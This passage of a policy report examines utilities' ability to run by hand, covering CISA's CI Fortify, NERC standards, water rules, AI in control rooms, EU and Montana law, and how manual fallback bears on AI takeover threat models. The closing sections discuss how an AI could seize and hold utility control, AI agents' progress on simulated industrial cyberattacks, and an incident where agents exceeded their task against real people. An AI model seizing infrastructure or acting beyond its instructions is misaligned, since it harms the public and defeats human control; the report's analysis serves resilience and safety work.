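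CISA followed with a broader programme, CI (critical infrastructure) Fortify, on 5 May 2026. It aims to keep essential services going during a war or similar crisis. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA told operators to assume that phones, internet links and suppliers would be unreliable and that intruders would already have some access to their OT. The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks* reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, also named the speed of AI-assisted attacks as a concern behind the programme.

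CI Fortify has two parts, isolation and recovery. To prepare for isolation, a utility first identifies customers who can't go without its service, such as a military base, and decides the least it must deliver to them. It then works out which equipment it needs for that and rewrites its plans so it can run safely "for weeks to months" with its outside connections cut.

Recovery is for when isolation fails and intruders disable equipment. By then, staff should have documented their systems, kept backups, and practised replacing equipment or switching to manual operation. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), takes this to mean tabletop exercises and drills, "not merely written plans". Drills are much stronger preparation than tabletop exercises.

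Andersen pointed out that energy companies can favour one customer over another, while water systems aren't really designed to, according to CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate 'weeks to months' in isolation*. A grid operator short of power can disconnect one district to keep a hospital supplied, but when a water utility's pumps stop, the hospital draws on the same tower as everybody else.

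CISA (2026) announced more detailed guidance on isolation on 28 July, two days after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems began. Agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also signed it. The timing was presumably a coincidence, since the Australians had been consulting industry for a year.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *CI Fortify* (2026) sets out six steps for operators to prepare. They identify their vital systems and critical customers, group networks by importance and exposure, and map every connection to the vital systems. Then they build points where staff can disconnect those systems, and write and test a plan for disconnecting them.

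The guidance includes an invented electricity transmission company that disconnects in five stages:

1. Staff working from home lose access to the OT.
2. Staff on the company's premises lose remote access too.
3. The company cuts all connections between OT and its other networks.
4. It cuts its less important connections to other companies' OT.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

The company should decide in advance what triggers each stage. From the second stage on, an engineer who normally adjusts the system from an office has to go to the equipment or the control room.

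The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems from time to time, because a test of only some may miss a dependency. For example, operators might be unable to log in because the server that checks their passwords is on the office network. The agencies also recommend that operators keep a paper copy of the plan.

### An isolated utility can still run on computers

Isolation involves less manual operation than the guidance might suggest, and a utility could follow the isolation advice completely without operating any equipment by hand. If a power company has its own fibre cables, its control room can keep operating unstaffed substations through them after cutting every outside link. Much of the manual work that isolation creates is between the isolated network and its neighbours. Under the original Australian advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025),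 staff would probably have to take over whatever computers used to do there. For example, they might carry meter readings to the billing department or phone a generation schedule through to another company.

Cutting outside links also does little about malware already inside. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of Xage Security, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that "isolation on its own is not enough" if a company lacks control within its own systems. His firm sells security products, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but CISA also assumes that intruders will already have some access, which supports his point. The recovery advice is therefore more important for the manual fallback than the isolation advice, although the July guidance gives far more detail on isolation.

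Preparing for isolation still helps people who have to work by hand. The agencies told operators to stop depending on outside suppliers and warned that in a crisis everyone would be competing for the same fuel, chemicals and repair firms. A town that uses 25 cubic metres of water an hour and adds 1 gram of chlorine to each cubic metre needs 600 grams of chlorine a day, or 4.8 litres of a solution containing 125 grams per litre. Ninety days' supply is 432 litres, a little over two large drums. That is easy enough to store, but the solution weakens with age, so the operator would have to keep testing the water and raising the dose.

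The July guidance accepts that organisations with widely scattered sites may be unable to isolate them all and may have to rely on encrypted links over a phone company's network. Complete physical isolation at every site is unfeasible for many utilities, according to *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) from WaterISAC, the US water industry's centre for sharing security information.

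### Australia's three months

CISA modelled CI Fortify on the Australian advice of October 2025, which sets a firmer target. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, wants operators to be able both to keep critical services running for three months in isolation and to rebuild their vital systems completely. It noted that the rebuilt system might have to start with some manual processes.

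In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, Heidi Hutchison, an assistant director-general at the agency, explained why the target is three months. She said a company can manage without its billing system for a week or two, but three months would hurt, so the longer target makes managers plan properly. She called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience".

Three months is more than six times as long as Childersburg expected to run without SCADA. The comparison is rough, because Childersburg had switched off its SCADA system, while an isolated utility may still have one. But both need extra staff for as long as the arrangement lasts, and the Australian Signals Directorate acknowledged that staffing levels would affect whether a company could manage it at first.

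This advice doesn't require any Australian operator to meet the target. The agency isn't a regulator, and Hutchison said the Department of Home Affairs would decide what, if anything, became mandatory. The July document uses "must" throughout, but according to its disclaimer, the word marks good practice and operators should check their own legal duties. Australia has a clearer target than the United States but, so far, no stronger obligation to reach it.

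Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also has a non-binding guide to preparing for a severe cyber threat. Norway's regulation on preparedness in the power sector is binding and sets stricter requirements for more important facilities, so Norwegian power companies may have legal duties on manual operation and staffing that Australian companies don't. Other European countries may have similar rules.

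### Who pays, and what the assessments found

Utilities pay most of the cost of following the guidance, and their customers eventually pay for it too. Hutchison expected that operators would need to invest in understanding the guidance and possibly in changing how they build their systems. She hoped that publishing it now would help them include the work in their multi-year investment plans. Neither government appears to have set aside money to help utilities follow the advice.

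CISA itself is assessing how well individual companies could cope. In May 2026, Andersen said the first few assessments had begun as a pilot, but he wouldn't name the companies or say how many there were. The agency's regional offices, which had lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced moves, were to do much of the work. The administration had approved 329 new hires across CISA, and Andersen said the regional teams were a high priority.

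By November, CISA had identified about 100 companies for its first round of talks, and its talks with some of them have included these assessments. According to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026), the agency compared a government list of companies whose services matter most to the economy, public safety and defence with five or six years of intelligence about which companies foreign adversaries seemed to value. It started with the companies that appeared in both, and it also wants to talk to their power and telecommunications suppliers.

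The only result so far is Andersen's description of the assessments as "really really good conversations". CISA hasn't published how many of the companies could run in isolation, for how long, or whether any switched to manual operation to find out. It wants to learn what works and what doesn't, so it may publish more once it has finished.

The choice of companies makes sense if the aim is to protect the country in a war, but it does little for a town like Braham. Power Magazine also reports that the assessments prioritize infrastructure the military depends on.

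Smaller utilities have lost some free cybersecurity help. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that in September CISA's regional staff would stop offering six kinds of assessment, partly because of workload. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI reported in *CISA Scraps 6 Free Cybersecurity Assessments for Critical Infrastructure Operators* that CISA's stated reason was to reduce duplication.

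One of the six assessments covered a company's dependence on outside suppliers, which is much of what CI Fortify tells operators to work out. The agency now directs operators to its performance goals instead. For a two-person public works department, reading those goals is a poor substitute for a visit from someone who asks what happens when the phone line fails.

CI Fortify could gain some force without becoming law. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects regulators, insurers or a court to ask awkward questions if a company ignored it and then had an incident. The firm has a reason to stress this risk because it advises companies on it, but the prediction is plausible. A general counsel worried about a lawsuit may be able to get funding for a drill when an operations manager couldn't.

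### What grid operators have to prove

The power industry in most of North America already has binding standards for handling the loss of a control room and restarting after a blackout. NERC writes them, and government regulators approve and enforce them. The table below gives the main tests and training in three NERC standards: *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* and *RM17-12 Reliability Standard EOP-006-3*. British Columbia adopted these versions of the first two in October 2020, and FERC lists all three among the standards it has approved. A reliability coordinator is the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area.

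| Duty | How often | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to backup control | Every year | Running on the backup for two hours without a break |
| Check that the restoration plan would work | Every five years | Analysis of a real event, computer simulation or a test |
| Test each blackstart generator | Every three years | Starting it without help from the grid and showing that it can energise equipment |
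| Train control-room operators in restoration | Every year | Training on set topics, with no minimum length |
| Train field switching staff who have unusual restoration tasks | Every two years | Two hours |
| Hold restoration drills led by the reliability coordinator | Twice a year | A drill, an exercise or a simulation |

The control-room test is live, but it tests a backup set of computers. The backup has to provide monitoring, control, logging and alarms, and operators must have it fully working within two hours of losing the main control room. This is good protection against a fire, as is POWERGRID's second national centre. The two sites must not depend on each other, but that rule doesn't obviously stop a company from running the same software at both.

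The standard doesn't require a third site in case both are out of action. A company's plan must include ways to manage the risk while either site is down, which could include manual operation. The company chooses these measures, and the standard doesn't require a separate test of them.

This standard also applies only to organisations that run the high-voltage grid or balance supply and demand across it. An American company that only distributed power locally, as the companies attacked in Ukraine in 2015 did, would have no duty under it.

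The blackstart test comes closest to showing that part of the manual fallback works, because staff have to start a real generator. But it covers only the first step of building an island, and the company can simulate the crews' switching at substations indefinitely.

Two hours every two years is very little training for those crews. Many of the tasks are ordinary switching that they do anyway, and the requirement covers only the tasks outside their normal work. But people forget tasks they rarely do, and the standard would allow a company to teach these in a classroom.

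Neither the restoration standard nor the control-room standard requires a company to switch off SCADA and run part of its grid by hand. The yearly pipeline test comes closer to requiring manual operation, but a company can pass it by showing that it would shut down safely.

One reasonable argument for accepting simulation is that crews who practise on a live transmission grid could black out a city. Companies could reduce the risk by testing one substation at a time while the control room watches, ready to take over. These tests would reveal stiff switches, dead radios and missing drawings, but not whether 50 crews and one control room could coordinate for a day. That coordination is probably better practised in a simulator.

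### The dispute over water rules

Water utilities have no national equivalent of NERC's standards. In March 2023, the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to state inspections of public water systems. Inspectors would have had to check the security of a system's OT and treat serious weaknesses as defects for the utility to fix. The EPA did this through a memorandum reinterpreting existing rules, without the public comment that a new rule normally needs.

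Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued the EPA over the memorandum, and two trade associations, the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, joined them. They argued that the EPA had exceeded its powers and that small systems couldn't afford the cost. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it that October. That left Congress to decide whether water utilities should have binding security rules.

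Two bills now before Congress differ on this question. Patrick Miller, a consultant who has worked with the power industry's standards for two decades, compares the bills in Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* and admits that this experience probably makes him more biased than average.

Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act on 13 August 2026, a few weeks after the attacks. It would have the EPA write tiered standards, assess water systems and order them to fix significant weaknesses. States with enough capacity could do most of the enforcement. The bill would also add $300 million a year for cybersecurity to the federal-state funds that finance water projects.

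The other bill, H.R. 2594, from April 2025, would create an organisation made up largely of water utilities to write and enforce the requirements, which the EPA would approve. Miller describes it as close to a copy of the arrangement that created NERC for the power industry. Neither bill had received a hearing by the end of August, though Schiff's office was considering adding his to a larger package before the end of the year.

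Both bills would mainly determine who writes the rules. The EPA or the new organisation would then decide whether to include a test of manual operation. Judging by NERC's record, an industry-led body can produce detailed, enforceable standards without requiring anyone to run equipment by hand.

Opponents of mandates have a strong point about cost. Suppose a water operator costs $85,000 a year in pay and benefits. Adding one would cost $50 a year for each of Braham's 1,700 residents, compared with 34 cents for each of the 250,000 people served in Clayton County. A rule that requires the same staff time everywhere would therefore cost about 150 times as much per person in Braham as in Clayton County.

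The proposed $300 million would do little to change that. Split equally among some 50,000 community water systems, it would come to $6,000 each, with nothing left for sewage systems. If only a tenth of them shared it, each would get $60,000, still less than the cost of that one operator.

The argument for mandates is that most of the harm from a utility's failure falls on others. A utility that puts off hiring saves the salary, while its customers boil their water, the hospital brings in tankers, and neighbouring towns wait longer for the contractor they share. Voluntary advice is also most likely to reach managers who were already worried. These are good reasons to require something of every utility, but they don't justify requiring the same paperwork from a small town as from a large city.

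A yearly test of manual operation would be one of the cheaper requirements. In a town of Braham's size, two employees could run the well and treatment plant by hand for one eight-hour day. At $40 an hour each, their time would cost $640, or about 38 cents per resident. They could do it in daylight with the automatic alarms still on, so that a mistake with the chlorine wouldn't reach anyone's tap. The test would show the state which towns can operate by hand and help those towns find switches that no longer work.

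## AI in utility control rooms

A yearly test of manual operation could also show whether a utility's staff can work without AI. Most AI in utility operations is machine learning, software that uses patterns in past data to make predictions or decisions. Utilities use it to forecast supply and demand, to advise operators and, at some plants, to adjust equipment directly. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many utilities use it in each of these ways.

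CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from Australia and five other countries, describes predictive models as typically used near the equipment and in control rooms, and large language models as used mostly for business tasks. It lists established and potential uses together, so it doesn't show how many utilities have installed either kind of model.

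### Forecasting

Grid operators have to match generation to demand, and clouds can cut a country's solar output within an hour. Britain's grid operator worked with Open Climate Fix, a nonprofit, on a machine-learning model that uses satellite images to forecast solar output a few hours ahead. The operator's control room uses the forecast to decide how much other generation to keep ready.

Better forecasts save fuel because operators can keep less generation running in reserve. In a hypothetical case, operators keep 1,000 megawatts of gas generation in reserve because their solar forecast could be wrong by that much. If a new model halves the error, they need only 500 megawatts, and customers no longer pay to keep the other 500 running.

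The AI forecast can reduce the reserve that operators keep, though it leaves manual controls unchanged. If the model fails on a cloudy afternoon, operators need back the 500 megawatts of reserve they gave up, and a power station that has gone cold may take hours to start. They can return to an older forecasting method, as long as they remember that it needs the larger reserve.

### Advice to operators

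In work published in 2012, Con Edison, New York City's power company, and researchers at Columbia University used machine learning to rank electrical cables and manholes by their risk of failure. Such a ranking helps a company repair a cable before it fails, and crews still inspect and repair it in the usual way.

Other tools advise on how to run the system. TenneT, the operator of the Dutch high-voltage grid, developed GridOptions, which suggests how to relieve an expected overload by changing the connections at substations. A large grid has far more possible combinations of connections than a person could check, so the tool may find a cheap solution that the staff would have missed. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, the utility PG&E introduced a generative AI tool that helps staff search the plant's technical documents.

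This kind of help could be especially useful where staff are scarce. Braham's two-person public works department can't watch every reading overnight, but software could, and it could wake someone when a pump starts running abnormally. A document search could also help a new employee find a drawing that a retired colleague knew by heart. It would help in an emergency only if it still worked with the outside connections cut.

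The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills to run equipment manually. This warning applies Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI advice. An operator who reads the AI's answer before forming a view gets less practice at diagnosing faults, even if they still make the decision. Psychologists call the tendency to go along with a machine's answer automation bias.

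Too many false alarms can cause the opposite problem, where staff learn to ignore the model. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps a day, one of which is about to fail. It catches 90 percent of failing pumps and wrongly flags 2 percent of healthy ones. On average, it raises about 20 false alarms and 0.9 real ones a day, so only about 4 percent of its alarms are real. The agencies therefore tell utilities to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur, because a model that catches most faults can still raise mostly false alarms.

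They also recommend training staff to check the AI's output against a voltage reading, a temperature sensor or their own senses, for example. This training also helps prepare crews for manual fallback, since they need the same skill when they lose SCADA.

### Direct control

K-water, South Korea's state water company, uses AI at its Hwaseong treatment plant to set chemical doses and adjust other stages of treatment while operators supervise. One chemical used in water treatment is a coagulant, which makes fine dirt clump together and settle. Operators traditionally choose the dose with a jar test, stirring different amounts into water samples to see which clears best.

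The right coagulant dose changes when a storm muddies the river. An AI that reads the sensors continuously can respond at night, when a small plant might have nobody there to do a jar test. It can also avoid the extra coagulant that a cautious operator might add. For ordinary changes in the water, the AI may well set the dose better than a tired operator.

When AI directly controls chemical dosing at a water treatment plant, an operator who used to choose the dose several times a day does so only when the AI can't. That is likely to be when the water is unusual, because a model is least reliable in conditions missing from its training data. The operator then has to handle a harder case with less practice.

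Introducing AI may not affect the hand controls. The AI can send a target dose to the ordinary controller, which still runs the feed pump, and someone can still turn the pump's selector switch to "hand". A utility could therefore keep all its manual switches but still lose much of the skill needed to use them.

### What the agencies recommend

The agencies advise utilities to limit active AI control of equipment without a person taking part in the decision. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI may be too slow for some control tasks. They are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

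They also advise utilities to:

- set limits on performance and safety beyond which control returns to a system without AI
- include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency procedures
- seek terms from suppliers that let the operator switch AI features off
- ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection

The agencies want any process that uses AI to have a failsafe that reverts to "traditional automation or manual". A utility could follow this advice by going back to an ordinary PLC program, which is usually sensible when only the AI has failed. But practising that switch doesn't give a crew practice in running the plant by hand, which they would have to do if the PLC failed too.

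The old program can also go out of date. If the AI has run a treatment plant with smaller safety margins for three years, the settings that engineers chose before installing it may no longer suit the plant. Someone has to keep those settings current and test them occasionally.

The guidance is voluntary. The agencies recommend training and extensive testing of the AI itself, but they don't say how often a plant should be run without it. Their advice on manual operation seven months earlier had the same gap.

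### Approving an action and running the plant

Suppose an AI recommends a higher coagulant dose, and the dose changes only if an operator clicks "approve". The operator makes the decision, but may have no idea what the next dose should be if the AI stops working that night.

| What the operator can do | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Approve or reject a dose | Enough knowledge to recognise a bad one, and time to think |
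| Stop the AI | A control that works and the authority to use it |
| Return to the ordinary program | Current settings and working sensors |
| Treat the water by hand | A jar test, a working feed pump, recent practice and enough staff to keep going |

Operator approval is still useful because it slows errors down, and even an inexperienced operator might reject a dose ten times the usual one. How useful it is depends on the workload. An operator who receives 40 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each, but one who receives 400 has 72 seconds, too little for a five-minute check.

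A high approval rate doesn't show whether operators are checking the AI's recommendations. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, an operator who approves everything without looking will be too. A utility could find out by mixing wrong recommendations into a simulator session and counting how many the operators catch.

Operators can remain able to run a plant by hand without approving the AI's decisions. Where AI sets the doses automatically, operators who do a jar test every week and run the plant by hand for a day each year would be a better fallback than operators elsewhere who click "approve" all day, but they would be less likely to stop a single bad dose before it happened. A utility that wants both kinds of protection has to arrange for both manual practice and operator approval.

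The approve button also normally depends on the plant's computers, so an operator who sees false readings may reasonably approve a harmful action.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published nine days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Duties for a separate category, AI in certain regulated products, start on 2 August 2028.

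From December 2027, suppliers will have to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure.

Utilities will also have duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists under "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use AI. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the AI presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

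Neither article requires a utility to be able to run the plant without the AI. The duty to suspend the AI does give utilities an indirect reason to keep that ability, since a waterworks that couldn't treat water without it would have to either break the law or cut off its customers. Other EU or national laws can add stricter duties. But an inspector who checked only these two articles could approve a plant where staff can stop the AI but nobody knows how to run the plant afterwards.

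The Act also won't cover much of the AI that utilities use. Under the amended text, software used only for non-safety purposes such as efficiency or convenience isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would narrow the scope further by limiting the duties to organisations that a government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate EU law, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The duties would not apply to the same AI in a smaller, undesignated waterworks.

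The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as an example of a high-risk system. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk are demand forecasts, outage warnings to a grid control centre, and patrol robots in heating plants. The Commission reasons that the outage warning is not high-risk because it is one of several precautions and the operator decides how to respond.

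This is fair as long as the operator could manage without the warning. After ten years of good warnings, though, operators may have stopped looking for trouble themselves, which would make the AI more important to safety than it was when the utility bought it. The examples don't cover that change.

High-risk AI systems are hard to tell apart from other AI systems in some cases. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it flags anomalies for a human operator to check. One product could easily do both. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, before the amended wording became law in July, so it may still change these distinctions.

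AI that a utility puts into service before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline may apply to a city-run waterworks but probably not to a private power company. Utilities keep control equipment for many years, so some AI could stay exempt for a long time, depending largely on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

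### What Montana enacted

Montana legislators removed the strongest requirement from Senate Bill 212, the Right to Compute Act, before passing it. The bill originally required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The bill as introduced, published by the Montana Legislature (2025), also called for a policy that operators would test and review every year. The policy had to include a plan for keeping the facility running and under control without the AI.

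That would have been close to a legal duty to maintain a fallback, though an operator might have met it with conventional automation. The enacted law includes none of it. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) records that the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025 but still lists it under a title about "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), which took effect on approval, requires an operator to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the AI. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. The section doesn't require a stop button, a human overseer or a test, and a utility may switch the AI on before writing the policy.

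The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) doesn't make clear which control systems it covers. It applies the duty to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but doesn't define that phrase. Opening a floodgate surely has consequences, but a supplier might argue that adjusting a pump is a "narrow procedural task", which the Act excludes.

The rest of the Act may make a stronger rule harder to adopt. State and local restrictions on the private use of computing that infringe on property or free-expression rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Act lists a risk management policy for AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, but doesn't mention manual controls. If a Montana agency wanted private utilities to prove they could run without AI, it could argue that this requirement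 wouldn't limit how much AI they use. A utility that objected to the cost might challenge that argument in court.

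## What follows for AI takeover threat models

The European and Montana laws cover AI that a utility has chosen to install, but in an AI takeover, AI systems could gain power that nobody chose to give them. Anyone who proposes a threat model for this has to explain where that power would come from and why people couldn't recover it. The best-known threat models give utilities a fairly small part, and some leave them out entirely, even though utilities are an obvious candidate for the source of that power. Everyone depends on utilities, and computers already run much of their equipment.

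### Where utilities appear in the threat models

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. If such a system had goals its developers didn't intend, it might try to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith argued that permanently losing power to AI this way would be an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. In May 2022 he put its probability by 2070 at more than 10 percent.

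He lists eleven factors that could affect whether an AI's attempt to gain power succeeds, among them money, secrecy, computing power and human labour. He mentions utilities under two of them. He writes that automated infrastructure, including electrical grids, "seems much easier" for such an AI to control than infrastructure that needs human labour. Under destructive capacity, he includes attacks on, or "sufficient indifference to", the conditions people need to survive, such as water and energy. He thinks an AI could also gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the premises of his argument in a table, and none of them requires an AI to control a utility.

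Carlsmith's comment about human labour is almost a claim about manual fallback, but an unstaffed substation may still have working local controls. Automation affects how easily an AI could gain control of a utility, and manual fallback affects how easily it could keep control.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose influence over the main systems of society as AI improves, without any sudden leap in technology or openly hostile AI. This threat doesn't depend on utilities, and water and electricity could keep flowing normally throughout. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar pathway, in which AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford basic necessities, and manual control of a water system wouldn't help those who can't pay their water bills.

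The same paper also describes a slower loss of control, in which minor disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Manual fallback would matter more in that scenario, since a utility can lose its experienced operators without anyone noticing until an emergency. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Such progress presumably requires reliable electricity.

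A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or geoengineering. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study found that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, but could still cause great devastation if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. A RAND scientist similarly argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction "wouldn't be that easy". None of RAND's three cases is about utilities. Extinction is also a more extreme outcome than takeover, because an AI could hold power over humanity permanently without wiping it out.

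The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, treats loss of control as a hypothetical risk. ASIS International summarises the report's definition as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, with control very hard or impossible to regain. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. IISD reports that the experts also called for stronger critical infrastructure as part of society's general resilience to AI-related harm. This would be sensible whether the harm came from a criminal using AI, a software fault or an AI with its own goals.

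### Three things that would have to be true

An argument that control of utilities could lead to a takeover needs three premises:

1. An AI could gain control of utility systems.
2. People could not take that control back by hand.
3. The resulting leverage would last.

A strong manual fallback mainly weakens the second premise, but it can also weaken the third by shortening the time in which an AI could use its leverage.

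The premises aren't independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first has a 50 percent chance of being true, the second 20 percent if the first is true, and the third 10 percent if both are. The chance that all three are true is then 1 percent (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). But estimates like these might be based on experience with human hackers. An AI capable enough to make the first premise true might also be unusually good at obstructing repairs and keeping what it had gained. If that raised the second figure to 40 percent and the third to 30, the chance that all three are true would be 6 percent.

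Even a perfect manual fallback would leave the other routes to takeover open. As an illustration, if the total risk of takeover were 10 percent and a fifth of it depended on controlling utilities, a fallback that always worked would reduce the total to 8 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of the real share, but it could be much smaller than a fifth, since utilities don't appear in several of the main threat models.

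### Could an AI gain control?

Human intruders have already taken control of equipment at power companies, a Norwegian dam and dozens of American water systems. An AI with the same hacking skill could presumably do so too, so the best evidence on whether AI could take control of utility equipment comes from tests of how well it can hack.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks without human help. One of these networks, called Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system, and a complete attack on it takes seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps of the industrial attack, and the best attempt reached three.

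In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to complete the industrial test, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking OT, because it had got stuck on the IT part of the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of the same model had become the first to complete the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

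The test had only ten attempts, so its three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The test was also easier than a real attack on a well-run utility. The network was small, the model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. A simulated attack ends when the model reaches its goal, so the result doesn't show how long an AI could keep control of a plant while staff tried to remove it.

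AISI doesn't appear to have published a newer result on an industrial network. One reason may be that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident it disclosed in August. In that incident, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. This one incident shows that AI agents can act outside their instructions in the real world, but it doesn't show that they were trying to gain lasting power.

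AISI ran a harder test in November, on a network called Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December. Despite its name, the network represents a commercial research company and is unrelated to power supply. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as better protected than the institute's earlier company network, with no weakness planted for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168.

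AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for this test, so an ordinary user of the public version shouldn't get the same results. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits: no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, the model that failed the industrial test in April had got stuck on the IT part, and by November newer models could get through a much harder IT network. A newer industrial result would therefore probably be higher than the one from May.

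AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. The strongest models that spring exceeded the trend. Utilities replace control equipment over decades, so they would be unwise to plan on AI being unable to get into their systems. CISA already tells operators to assume that intruders will have some access to their OT during a crisis, which seems the right assumption for AI takeover too.

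No one has published a test of an AI against a well-defended utility with staff on duty, or against many utilities at once. But an AI might not need to break in if the utility already lets it adjust equipment, though ordinary controllers usually enforce limits on those adjustments.

### Could people take it back by hand?

Hand controls have an advantage over almost every other defence against a very capable AI, because no amount of intelligence lets it remotely turn a valve that has no motor or change the setting of a spring. Greater intelligence may let it defeat a defender's software, but a crew that has switched a pump to a truly hardwired control no longer needs to keep the AI out of the pump's software.

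Past attacks by humans give some reason for confidence. Crews restored power by hand in Ukraine in 2015, and small American water utilities kept most customers supplied in 2026. But these attacks caused only temporary losses of control, mostly with little physical damage, and the attackers didn't keep adapting to what the crews did. Carlsmith also suggests that copies of an AI could coordinate much better than groups of people. If so, many utilities might be more likely to fail at once than past attacks suggest, and in that case they couldn't rely on borrowing staff from one another.

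The premise is least convincing for water systems with storage and a few staff who know the plant, and for substations that still have local controls. It is much more convincing for wind, solar and battery sites, which people can't run by hand. The evidence is thin on whether people could restart a whole region and run it by hand for months, because the operators in the FERC and NERC study hadn't tried this on a live grid.

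People can also regain control without manual operation, by replacing a controller or reloading its program from a clean copy, as staff did at the Polish heating plant. But the intruder may get back in. If the utility can run well by hand in the meantime, staff have time to find out how the intruder got in and rebuild the system before reconnecting it.

Without any manual fallback, staff would have to choose between running the plant with a computer they don't trust and having no service. They would not have permanently lost control of the site, because they could still shut the plant down and rebuild it, though a long rebuild might do terrible harm.

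### From a short outage to permanent control

Writers sometimes move quickly from "an AI could attack the grid" to "an AI could take over". There are several possible outcomes between an attack and a takeover, and the manual fallback has a different effect on each:

| Outcome | What it would require | What the manual fallback can do |
|---|---|---|
| Brief disruption | Interfering with a service for hours or days | Often restore the service, if staff and local controls are available |
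| Long outage | Breaking equipment, or preventing repairs for weeks or months | Keep undamaged equipment running, if there are enough people |
| Coercion | A believable threat that people would pay a high price to avoid | Make a threat to cut off the service less costly |
| Permanent control | Keeping people from intervening, with no end | Help people who can still reach the equipment and want to use it |

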